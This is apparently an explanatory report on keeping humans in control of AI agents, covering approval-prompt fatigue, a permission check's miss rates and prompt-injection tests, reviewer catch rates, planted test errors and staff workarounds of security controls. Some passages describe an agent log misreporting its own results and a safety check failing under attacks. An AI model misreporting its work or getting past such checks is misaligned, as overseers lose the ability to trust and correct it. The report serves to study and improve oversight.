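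The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it represents only about nine actions out of 52, and the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested an early version on deliberately ambiguous requests, and it missed a far larger share. Anthropic has since strengthened the check, and its miss rate then fell from 12% to 7% in tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, that used attacks designed to find its weaknesses.

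The day after the August figures came out, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed on his blog that approval fatigue is real and that an automatic check is better than constant prompts. But he pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone ahead. He was more worried about prompt injection than about accidents. Anthropic had commissioned a test in which none of 720 prompt injection attacks succeeded against three of its models in auto mode, and Willison wanted independent confirmation. The test is also weaker evidence for the check than it may seem, because Anthropic's latest models resisted all but 0.09% of the attacks with permission checks switched off.

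Willison's 11% matters more as agents do more work. The testers let through nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as the check did. If a company switched to the check and then let its agents take eight times as many actions, about as many harmful ones would get through as before. Anthropic reports that team and enterprise users who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. That is far less than an eightfold increase, but companies that run agents overnight could reach one.

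Anthropic advises that people should still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, although its own study found that people were poor reviewers. This advice makes sense if the reviewer reads only a few requests, knows the system and has time to think. The testers in the study were not in that situation.

### How more prompts can make an agent less safe

The simulation by Turan, in which reviewers tire, shows how this can happen. A reviewer's reliability depends on how many prompts she has already seen. Let *n* be the position of a prompt in her day and *C* her capacity, meaning the number of prompts she can read with full attention. If the *n*th prompt is dangerous, the chance that she notices is

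*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

With a capacity of 25, she catches every dangerous action among the first 25 prompts. Her reliability then falls by two percentage points with each prompt, to 90% at the 30th and 60% at the 45th, until it reaches 20% at the 65th and stays there.

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a day, and one of them, equally likely to be any of the 200, is dangerous. If every action goes to the reviewer, her chance of catching the dangerous one is her average reliability over the day. Her reliability is 100% for the first 25 prompts, averages 59% over the next 40, and is 20% for the last 135. Her average for the day is therefore (25 × 1 + 40 × 0.59 + 135 × 0.2) / 200, or about 38%.

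Now suppose that an automatic filter sends her only 40 actions, with a 90% chance that the dangerous one is among them. Her reliability is again 100% on the first 25 prompts and averages 84% on the other 15, so her average over all 40 is (25 + 12.6) ÷ 40, or 94%. The chance of catching the dangerous action is therefore 0.9 × 0.94, or about 85%.

| | Prompts a day | Chance that the dangerous action reaches her | Chance that she notices it | Chance of catching it |
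|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 200 | 100% | 38% | 38% |
| Filtered | 40 | 90% | 94% | 85% |

The filter doesn't need to be very good. Even if it had only a 40% chance of sending the dangerous action to the reviewer, she would catch about as much as she does when she reviews every action.

Turan ran the simulation on his 125 difficult actions, with an AI model as the filter. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the best policy was to send her 64% of the actions, which let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending her every action let 57% through. Sending fewer than 64% was also worse, because the filter was weak on these actions and allowed too many dangerous ones by itself. For a reviewer with a capacity of 50, the best share to send rose to 72%.

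Sharing the work also helps in the model. If five colleagues each answered 40 of the 200 prompts, they would catch 94% of dangerous actions without a filter, for the same total reading time. In practice, four of them would know less about the task than the programmer who assigned it, so they would miss some things the programmer would notice. The model doesn't include this effect or the possibility that a reviewer recovers after a break.

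Turan assumed the shape of the curve and did not measure it, and he says his main result follows directly from that assumption. As a rough comparison, the catch rate of Anthropic's testers also fell as prompts accumulated, to less than a third of its early level, but it started at about 17% instead of 100%.

If the testers' catch rate were 17% for the first 50 prompts and 5% afterwards, a person who saw all 200 actions would catch the dangerous one 8% of the time. With the filter and 40 prompts, they would catch it about 15% of the time. Fewer prompts would nearly double the catch rate, but the dangerous action would still go ahead about 85% of the time. Fatigue can't explain most of these misses, because testers who had just started missed 83% of the dangerous commands.

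### What people catch when a prompt tells them more

One possible explanation is that a command on a screen does not give people enough information to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 80 volunteers. In one of its examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called "report", which it built from the raw invoices. The auditor is an approved recipient, and nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

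Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt and decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
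| The same facts, organized around the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organizing the facts around the action's effect may also have helped, but the estimated effect ranged from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more.

The best prompt took reviewers 17 seconds longer than the short description, which costs about 28 cents if a reviewer earns $60 an hour. People using it stopped 31 percentage points more of the unsafe requests, but they also refused about 6 points more of the harmless ones. At $25 for each false alarm, those refusals add $1.46 per prompt. If one request in a thousand is harmful, the best prompt pays for itself when a harmful action would cost more than about $5,600. It therefore suits changes to the live billing database but not edits to internal notes. The false-alarm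 rate would probably be lower in ordinary work, because half the requests people saw here were unsafe, which gave them good reason to be suspicious.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people were also much better reviewers than Anthropic's testers. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions. For another group, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions.

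Fewer prompts did not raise the catch rate here. Turan's curve would predict this, because even 18 prompts are well within a capacity of 25. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, which may be why people caught so many more harmful actions than Anthropic's testers did. But more than a third of the actions were harmful. Harmful actions are much rarer in most real work, which makes them easier to miss, so a company should not plan on catch rates as high as Yan's or Hossain and colleagues'.

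### Deciding which prompts to keep

Yan also let a third group of participants write rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. For each, they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that the assistant asked them about. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of overreaching actions, although they felt as much in control as the other groups. No task required reading private data, so choosing "never" for it would not have interfered with any task, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

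People usually say yes when an agent asks for approval, so asking is less cautious than it looks. A company should therefore allow or forbid an action outright wherever it can, and save approval prompts for actions whose risk depends on the circumstances.

Suppose a programmer answers 120 short approval prompts from an agent each day, at about 16 seconds each, which takes her 33 minutes. Her company then lets the agent take 70 of these actions without approval because they only read files or edit a separate branch. It leaves 30 commands on test systems to an automatic check and forbids 5 actions that nobody needs. The remaining 15 affect the live database or customers. Spending 33 seconds on each of those, with a fuller prompt, takes her about 8 minutes. The change saves her about 25 minutes a day and better protects customers from wrong bills.

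*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working set of approval rules for scientists who use agents to run computing workflows. Agents can read logs and documentation and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They must always ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home folder, because such a change could alter their own permissions. They must also ask before submitting a workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmation of routine commands.

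Reserving approval prompts for consequential actions also fits how people already use their attention. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 98% were more willing to grant read-only access.

It makes sense for a team to settle its approval rules together. *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in how much freedom they gave their agents, while differences between kinds of work explained 2%. Without common rules, the safety of a billing database may depend mostly on which developer is using the agent. Telling staff about past accidents may not help much. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43%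 of the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long the developers had used agents, though it does not show that knowing about incidents makes people careless.

Some of the most useful interruptions are questions about the task rather than requests for permission. Developers in the same survey stepped in mostly because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), and about half as often because it was about to run a risky command (34%). Over half wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. The agent that was told to "clean up old branches" could have asked which ones the user meant. The user could have answered in a few seconds, without having to work out what a command would do.

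## Making human review catch errors

After the approval prompts are trimmed, the programmer in the last example still gets 15 a day, and her colleagues still have to review the code, reports and budgets that agents produce. These reviews are worth keeping only if they catch errors. In the studies below, experienced people usually caught about half of the errors or fewer.

### How an agent's job title changes the review

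Some companies give their AI agents names, job titles and places on the organization chart. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance and then ran an experiment to find out whether this affects how carefully people check the agents' work. Emma Wiles is at Boston University, and her co-authors work for Boston Consulting Group. Of the managers surveyed, 23% said their company listed AI agents on a chart of its staff or workflows.

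The experiment had usable data from 813 participants. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budget documents containing planted errors. The documents were the same for all three groups, but the researchers told one group that the managers had drafted them with an AI tool, another that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had drafted them, and the last that a human employee called Alex had.

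Across the whole sample, the label made no significant difference, but it did among managers whose companies already listed agents on their charts. The detailed figures here come from a March 2026 draft. *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (Dunham, 2026) reports that the version published on 1 July has the same main result.

| Managers whose companies list agents on their charts | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
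|---|---|---|
| Share of errors caught | 37% | 30% |
| Share of flagged items that really were errors | 70% | 62% |
| Asked for another reviewer when a needless request carried a penalty | 50% | 72% |
| Share of responsibility managers assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Share of responsibility they assigned to the AI | 19% | 27% |

The headline 16% fall in error detection is in a score that combines the first two rows. The catch rate alone fell by about a fifth. Calling the author a human employee produced no such drop.

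The result comes from a small part of the sample. If 23% of the participants came from companies with agents on their charts, only about 60 saw each label. The shifts in responsibility are also statistically weaker than the fall in error detection. Companies that list agents are larger and more often in technology, but none of company size, industry or managers' own use of AI reproduced the pattern when tested separately. The descriptions also differed in more than the job title, since managers had "recently started using" the AI tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. That might be a sensible reason to check ALEX-3 less, but the human Alex had also been there for six months, and managers did not check his work less carefully.

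Wiles told Dunham that managers who asked for another reviewer were "kicking it down the road". That may be too harsh, because the experiment rewarded managers for asking for help when they had caught fewer than half of the errors and penalized them otherwise, and the average manager caught well under half. In companies with agents on their organizational charts, the AI employee label made managers about 17 percentage points more likely to choose correctly whether to ask for help.

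Extra reviewers can make up some of the loss. If each one catches errors at the same rate as the first reviewer and independently of them, managers would stop about 49% of errors under the tool label and 45% under the employee label, counting second reviews. The gap would shrink from 7 percentage points to 4, but the company would pay for 22 more second reviews per 100 managers.

### Who answers for an agent's mistakes

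Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, describes a company with an agent called Kevin, where people respond to an error by asking, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" Matthew Kropp, one of the BCG researchers, told Fortune (2026) that an AI cannot be accountable because nobody can hire it, fire it or review its performance. Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner who answers for its mistakes.

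Reviewers may also be blamed too much for errors. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) warns that pairing an employee with AI can make her seem the main person responsible for a bad outcome, even when she had little control over it. A manager could feel less responsible while checking ALEX-3's budget and still take most of the blame once the error was found. The paper recommends documenting who decides what and giving staff a safe way to report near misses.

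Whoever owns an agent therefore needs authority over it. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), which draws on interviews with 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management, traces many of workers' needs to mismatches between who makes a decision and who answers for it. Workers kept both roles where AI only assisted, but some automated underwriting systems issued approval decisions that went to customers. If a company makes a senior engineer the owner of the billing agent, and so the person blamed for its mistakes, she should be able to narrow its access, change its instructions and switch it off.

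Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, recommends treating agents more like employees, with defined roles, clear boundaries and regular evaluation, partly because this helps staff accept them. This sounds like the opposite of Wiles's advice, but Fuller also wants people to stay responsible for oversight and risk, and a company can follow all his recommendations without giving the agent a name. The experiment offers little support for the idea that an employee label increases acceptance, since the label did not make managers keener to adopt AI. However, about 90% of them were already keen, so there was little room for an increase.

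The owner is not always the best reviewer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends choosing a reviewer who does not benefit from approving the agent's work. A programmer who needs the billing job fixed by Friday has a reason to approve the agent's fix. But a colleague with no stake in the change may not know enough to judge it. One practitioner whom Felder and colleagues interviewed described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction recorded deep in another team's wiki. Another said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head".

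A good reviewer for a change to live billing data might be a database engineer who knows the system and has no deadline that depends on the change. The programmer should still confirm that the change does what she wanted. A company should choose reviewers by how many errors they catch rather than by seniority, because in the model of Huang and colleagues, a very small difference in people's ability to spot errors can determine whether they check at all.

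### What people miss in an agent's log

Even a well-chosen reviewer has to find the mistake among everything the agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this problem using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

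In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could read its log, look at screenshots, correct the agent or take over the browser. They ended up with the wrong result in 1 of 9 attempts to put a pizza in an online cart, 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. In the failed pizza order, the log recorded three items in the cart when there were two, and the participant believed the log. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway.

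Participants found the logs long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer. That is a reasonable way to save time, but reviewers who do this can't easily tell whether the agent's total includes a real ticket price or an estimate.

In the second study, the researchers replaced the long log with three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its statements to screenshots, and a checklist gave the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants then judged answers from finished tasks, and two-thirds of those answers were wrong.

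| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of steps | 9 of 23 | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with linked screenshots | 12 of 23 | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 | 8.7 minutes |

Each summary came with different tasks, so the order could partly reflect which tasks were easier. Participants' written explanations are more revealing, because many who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process had looked reasonable. The flowchart showed them the process but left out the details where the errors were.

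The third study compared an improved version of the checklist with the ordinary log. The checklist marked whether the agent had met each requirement and linked to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the checklist and four without, and half of the answers were wrong. The checklist helped people reject wrong answers in 230 seconds instead of 271. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, or two more correct judgements out of 48.

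The checklist did not help people catch more errors. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either the log or the checklist. The small gain came entirely from participants rejecting fewer right answers. Those who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident with the checklist, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 with the log.

Participants could use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the checklist's benefit. But Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to the false confidence. A requirement got a tick whenever the agent's own log recorded it as met, even if it wasn't.

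### Why easier checks help and explanations can hurt

The expected-loss rule also applies to a person deciding whether to check an answer. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent's aquarium calculation is wrong, and that she would lose an hour if it were. Checking saves her six minutes on average, so she won't spend ten minutes looking up every price. If a link to the right line of the price list cuts the check to two minutes, checking becomes worthwhile. Felder and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on wrong AI output when engaging with it took less effort.

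Explanations don't necessarily make an AI's recommendations easier to check. Felder and colleagues cite studies in which explanations made people accept more recommendations whether or not they were correct, while sources could help people judge the recommendations better. A good explanation is useful evidence that an answer is right only if right answers come with good explanations much more often than wrong answers do.

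Suppose 20 of an agent's 100 answers are wrong. The agent gives a plausible account of its reasoning for 76 of the 80 right answers and 18 of the 20 wrong ones. Of the 94 answers with plausible accounts, 19% are wrong, so a plausible account is almost no evidence that an answer is right. Now suppose a linked page confirms the figure in 76 of the right answers but only 4 of the wrong ones. Of these 80 confirmed answers, 5% are wrong. A reader who trusts both kinds of support equally will trust the explanations too much.

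The reviewer of a billing repair should therefore see evidence that does not depend on the agent's description, such as a count of changed records taken directly from the database, alongside twenty old and new invoices. She can check this evidence, whereas a statement that "all invoices match" is only an explanation. She should also see the agent's assumptions, because reviewers rarely think to look for a decision that nobody mentioned. The checklist participants praised this feature, and some used it to find errors.

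Companies often don't keep or publish such evidence. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research. It found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the execution records or random seeds (the numbers that fix chance choices in a run) needed to reproduce a result. The survey covers published research systems, so companies' internal records may be better or worse.

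### Agreeing on a plan before the agent starts

People reject agents' plans far more often than they reject single commands, and mistakes are easier to fix before the agent has acted on them. Waypoint, a plan-review tool built by Felder and colleagues, applies several of the ideas above. It marks which of the plan's assumptions have evidence in the code and lists the alternatives the agent rejected. It also hides detail that only the agent needs and attaches a test or a human check to each stage.

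In the trial with 16 developers, each planned one new feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary planning mode of Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They made 83 separate comments, including requests and questions, with Waypoint and 54 without it. With Waypoint, 20 comments asked for tests or evidence, compared with 6 without it, and 15 corrected or added required behaviour, compared with 7.

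The researchers then had the agents carry out all 32 plans without help and checked whether they followed the developers' requests. Agents followed 31 of 33 requests with Waypoint and 11 of 18 with ordinary planning. Better review may not explain all of this large difference, because six of the seven requests that agents ignored under ordinary planning concerned tests, final checks or working in stages, and Waypoint instructs the agent to record evidence that it has passed each check.

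All 32 results passed the researchers' tests of required behaviour, and so did 16 more that agents produced without a plan. The tests were not very demanding. One result from ordinary planning passed even though the agent had left out the planned web and mobile parts.

Developers were more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan without further changes, but they did no better on a short quiz about the plan and the code. Some of the extra confidence may be justified, because the agents followed more of their requests. It would be safer to test whether the confidence is justified than to rely on how developers feel.

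Planning and revision took about ten minutes longer with Waypoint, including time when the agent was working, and carrying out the plan cost 86 cents more. At $60 an hour, the total extra cost is about $11 per feature. One participant would use Waypoint for a new feature but not for a small bug fix. That seems right, since $11 is a small cost for a change to how a company bills its customers but too much for correcting a typo.

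### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

A company can't tell from its approval records whether any of these changes help. Suppose two reviewers each see 1,000 changes, 20 of them harmful, and both approve 970:

| | Harmful changes rejected | Harmless changes rejected | Approved | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 18 | 12 | 970 | 90% |
| Reviewer B | 2 | 28 | 970 | 10% |

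Two reviewers can have identical approval records even though reviewer A lets 2 harmful changes through and reviewer B lets through 18. Counting the errors each reviewer catches is better than comparing approval records, but the company still doesn't know how many errors there were, because some that got through may take months to surface and others never will.

A company can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting some itself, because it knows how many it planted. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls these planted errors canaries. If a team plants 20 faulty changes and its reviewers stop 6, the catch rate is about 30%. Measuring the rate from a random sample of past work would require a very large sample when defects are rare. Jarmak (2026) illustrates this in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* with an example about AI models that grade agents' work, and it applies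 equally to people. If 20 of 1,000 items are defective, a random sample of 100 contains about two defects, so missing one of them lowers the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points.

Twenty planted errors per reviewer are too few to compare individuals. A reviewer who catches 6 of 20 could have a true catch rate between about 15% and 52%. For 30 of 100, the range narrows to about 22% to 40%. A team should therefore pool its reviewers' results, which also avoids ranking individuals on what may be luck.

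The billing team could plant new versions of errors from its own log, such as a script that charges some customers twice, among the ordinary requests. The system has to block a planted change even if the reviewer approves it, and should tell her right after she decides that it was a test. Anthropic used the same safeguard in its study of approval prompts.

Planted errors tend to make reviewers look better than they are, because people miss fewer errors when errors are common. A team should therefore plant few of them. It should also vary them, because reviewers will learn to recognize errors like those they have seen before. Planted errors can only represent mistakes that someone has thought of.

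Tests like these could also make reviewers feel their employer is trying to catch them out. The company should tell staff beforehand that it plants errors and how it will use the results, but not when the errors will appear. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests responding to a missed error with a break, a change of task or retraining. Counting missed errors in performance reviews would give people a reason to hunt for the planted ones and pay less attention to everything else.

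Other signs are easier to collect. Besides timing reviews, a team can watch whether reviewers stop asking for more information about risky changes. Felder and colleagues cite evidence that people who repeatedly review agents' code approve more of it and comment less. This could mean that the reviewers' attention is slipping or that the agents are improving. Planting errors is a good way to find out which.

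A planted error can also test whether a reviewer's rejection blocks a change. Jarmak distinguishes gates, which block rejected changes, from advisory reviews, which record the objection but allow the change to go ahead. A company may believe it has a gate and discover otherwise when a rejected test change reaches the live system.

### Designing oversight around the person

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that supervising agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires, so better displays are not enough. Current systems present the agent's activity in whatever form is convenient for the system and leave the user to keep up. Reviewers also lose the practice they need for the rare, difficult cases that automation leaves to them, a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983.

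The paper therefore starts from what a person needs to judge well. The reviewer writes down her own answer before seeing the agent's. She reviews related actions together, takes breaks, rotates between tasks and regularly does the work without AI. Her employer chooses her for her expertise and doesn't set targets that reward quick approval.

One reply is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The paper objects that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize as they happen. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Much of the paper's evidence for lasting harm to people's abilities comes from other kinds of AI use or from people's own reports.

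The stronger objection is that breaks, rotation and practice take time from the people whose time the agents were supposed to save. The paper doesn't estimate how much. In the ten-person team from the earlier example, checking commands on the live database took 3 hours a week and prevented 9 hours of damage, a net saving of 6 hours. If all ten people spent half a day each month working without AI, the practice would take about 9 hours a week, more than the checking saves. If only the two people who review database commands did it, it would take about 2 hours a week. It would then save as much time as it took if it kept their catch rate from falling by about a fifth, roughly the drop in the experiment when managers thought that ALEX-3 was an employee.

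Some of the paper's suggestions take almost no effort. For example, before opening the result of a billing repair, the reviewer can write down that she expects about 300 invoices to change. If the agent has changed 4,000, she will notice even if its explanation is excellent.

To test the expensive suggestions, a company could plant errors and compare the catch rates of reviewers who follow the new routine and reviewers who don't. Reliably detecting an improvement from 30% to 45% would take about 160 planted errors in each group. A large company could manage that in a few weeks. A team of ten would need more than seven months if each person saw one planted error a week.

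## Choosing security controls that staff will not work around

If a programmer switches off approval prompts, or pastes customer records into a chatbot her employer doesn't know about, no reviewer sees what happens. Researchers were studying such workarounds, meaning ways of getting work done that avoid an official control, long before AI agents existed. They mostly looked at passwords and encrypted memory sticks, and many of the people they interviewed cared about security but broke the rules anyway.

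### The compliance budget

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. The employees weighed a rule's drawbacks and benefits for themselves against those they thought it had for the company. *The Compliance Budget* concludes that people comply only up to a point, and that companies should manage this willingness as they manage money. Once staff have used it up, another rule achieves little, even if it is sensible.

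Suppose a programmer will put up with ten minutes of security chores a day. Logging in takes her four minutes and encrypting files takes three. A new rule requires her to approve an agent's commands, which takes another five minutes and brings the total to twelve. She will probably drop something, perhaps the encryption, because it is the easiest to skip. A security department that assessed each rule separately would have found all three reasonable.

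According to the summary slides *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, the burden people perceive matters more than the burden someone could measure. A ten-second prompt that breaks a programmer's concentration may therefore use up more of her willingness to comply than a one-minute login at nine in the morning. The University at Albany reports similar findings from its own research on security fatigue, in which tasks that were manageable one at a time added up to exhaustion and disengagement.

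Seventeen interviews can show how people reason about rules, but not how big the compliance budget is. The budget is also unlikely to be fixed, since Beautement and colleagues think organizations can shift the point at which people stop complying.

### When ignoring a rule is rational

Herley (2009) argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that people are often right to ignore security advice. For example, if an attack catches 1% of people each year and each victim spends ten hours sorting out the damage, the average loss is six minutes per person per year. Advice that prevented every such attack would therefore be worth following only if it took less than about one second a day, and very few precautions are that quick.

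Herley, who worked at Microsoft Research, then applied this to phishing, in which an attacker's email tricks people into giving away a password or opening a harmful link. He estimated that phishing caught 0.37% of users a year. If each victim spent ten hours cleaning up, that averaged 2.2 minutes per user. Inspecting web addresses for a minute a day would take each user 365 minutes a year, or 164 times as long. Banks usually refunded stolen money, so users mostly stood to lose time.

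He wanted security experts to find out how many people each attack harms, rank their advice by importance, and withdraw advice that no longer helps. Withdrawing advice is the hardest part, because whoever does it gains nothing and takes the blame if something goes wrong. He didn't conclude that security advice was useless, and he added a note that his paper should not encourage anyone to ignore security policies.

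Herley's calculation uses current losses as the upper limit on what security advice could save. That limit holds for new advice, but current losses may be low partly because some people already follow the old advice, so a company that withdraws a rule should watch whether losses rise.

The calculation can also come out differently for an employer, because one stolen password may expose a whole company. If 1,000 employees each spend a minute on a precaution every working day, it takes them about 3,800 hours a year, worth $230,000 at $60 an hour. If the precaution halves the chance of a break-in that would cost $4 million, it pays for itself when that chance would otherwise be above 11.5% a year. A company with valuable data might well decide the precaution is worthwhile. The employee still has little reason to follow it, because her manager judges her on whether the billing job works.

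### How staff build their own security

Staff who can't follow a rule often devise a substitute. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, called these substitutes shadow security because security departments and senior managers usually can't see them. They analysed interviews with 118 employees of a multinational company in the United States and Britain. All 118 understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it.

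| Obstacle | What staff did | Employees who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow connection to the company network | Kept copies of files on their own laptops | 12 |
| Slow approval of access | Used a colleague's login | 13 |
| Too many passwords | Wrote them down, often with some precaution | 37 |
| Controls that blocked the task | Found unofficial methods, such as having senders disguise a file's type | 43 |

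One new team member used other people's logins for about four months after joining, and was about to leave by the time he got access to the systems he needed. Another employee moved files on an unencrypted memory stick and deleted them afterwards as a precaution. Kirlappos and colleagues warn that such precautions create a false sense of security, because employees may not understand the risks they are trying to prevent.

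The company had little chance of learning any of this. Eight employees said that nobody seemed to act on the concerns they raised. Line managers often decided who could have access to what, but the three managers in the study had received no security training. Kirlappos and colleagues conclude that a lack of complaints is not evidence that a control works. They recommend using workarounds to identify which controls to redesign.

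The counts don't show how common each workaround was. The participants volunteered through a company newsletter, and the interviewers did not press them to admit anything, so the true numbers could be higher.

Shared logins would be more dangerous with agents. If the IT department takes four months to set up an account for the billing agent, a programmer may let it use hers. The agent can then do everything she can do, and the log records its commands under her name. Supplying a restricted account within a day would probably improve security more than another rule against sharing passwords.

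### A large test of phishing training

Kirlappos and colleagues relied on what people told them, but Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) measured what people did in response to phishing training, a very common control, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare organization, sent 19,789 employees simulated phishing emails in eight monthly rounds during 2023, using ten different emails. It randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. Four groups saw a training page if they clicked on the link, and the control group saw only an error message.

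Training reduced the share who clicked by 1.7 percentage points. Averaged across the ten emails, about 12.0% of people in the training groups clicked, compared with 13.8% in the control group. After adjusting for differences between the emails and other factors, the odds of clicking were 9.5% lower with training (95% confidence interval 5% to 14%). The wording of the email mattered far more. A message about their Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while one about vacation policy drew clicks from 30.8%. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once.

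For every 1,000 such emails, training prevented about 17 clicks but about 120 still happened, and an attacker may need only one. Measures that limit what a stolen password can do would also protect against those 120, without any effort from the people who clicked.

As Herley would have predicted, employees completed only 24% of the training sessions, and more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. Among employees given interactive training, the odds of later clicking were 19% lower for those who had completed a session than for those who had not. Ho and colleagues think the training itself may explain some of this difference, because finishing a static page brought no such benefit, but people who finish an interactive exercise may also already be more careful.

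The organization also required everyone to take a security course each year. Employees who had taken it recently were no less likely to click than those who had taken it many months earlier. This does not rule out a lasting benefit from taking the course once, but it does not support making thousands of people repeat it every year.

### Switched-off prompts and unapproved tools

Many programmers who use coding agents limit approval prompts or switch them off. Anthropic reported in August that by June 2026, 49.5% of people actively using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without a prompt. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off altogether.

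Many of these rules are much broader than they look. Suppose the programmer is tired of approving the billing tests, which are written in Python, and tells Claude Code to stop asking about Python. A Python program can delete files, change a database or send data to a website, so she has approved nearly everything the agent could do. According to Anthropic, 5% had rules that allowed any command, and another 43% had rules like the one for Python. Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of those who had written a rule, about a quarter of users had given their agents close to unlimited permission.

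These figures overstate the danger somewhat. Some of the sessions without prompts may have run in closed environments where the agent could do little damage, and some users were probably working on personal projects. Anthropic also published the figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automatic check. Still, the figures come from settings and recorded sessions, so they are better evidence than surveys in which people describe their own habits. The automatic check ignores rules broad enough to permit any command, but those rules take effect again if the user switches back to another mode.

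An employer could treat the rules its staff set for their agents as Kirlappos and colleagues treat workarounds, as evidence of where a control does not fit the work. If 40 of its 60 programmers have allowed the same test command, the prompt for that command probably disrupts work more than its protection justifies. The company could officially approve the command on a machine with no access to live data, then prohibit the broader rules. Team-level counts are enough to identify such commands.

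Administrators can also set the permission mode for the whole organization, but staff may then turn to a different tool. *Your Biggest AI Innovators Might Be Breaking the Rules* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,365 professionals by the American Management Association (AMA), which sells management training. In the survey, "shadow AI" had risen from 44% to 65% in a year. AMA uses the term for any use of AI "without a centralized approach", which could include use by an employee whose company has no AI policy, so the 65% can't be read as the share of staff who use forbidden tools.

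Trust in managers to use AI fairly and transparently rose from 39% to 81% over three years in the same survey series. If both trends are real, resentment of managers is not the main reason people use AI in their own way. According to AMA, they find the tools useful and will not wait for permission. Banning the tools would not reduce that demand, but an approved tool that does the same job might.

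### Zero trust

Zero trust, a widely used approach to security, sounds like pervasive distrust. *Zero Trust Architecture*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2020, describes security systems that never grant trust automatically. Older systems checked users when they entered the company network, so an attacker who got inside could often move freely from one system to another. Zero trust moves the checks as close as possible to each thing worth protecting.

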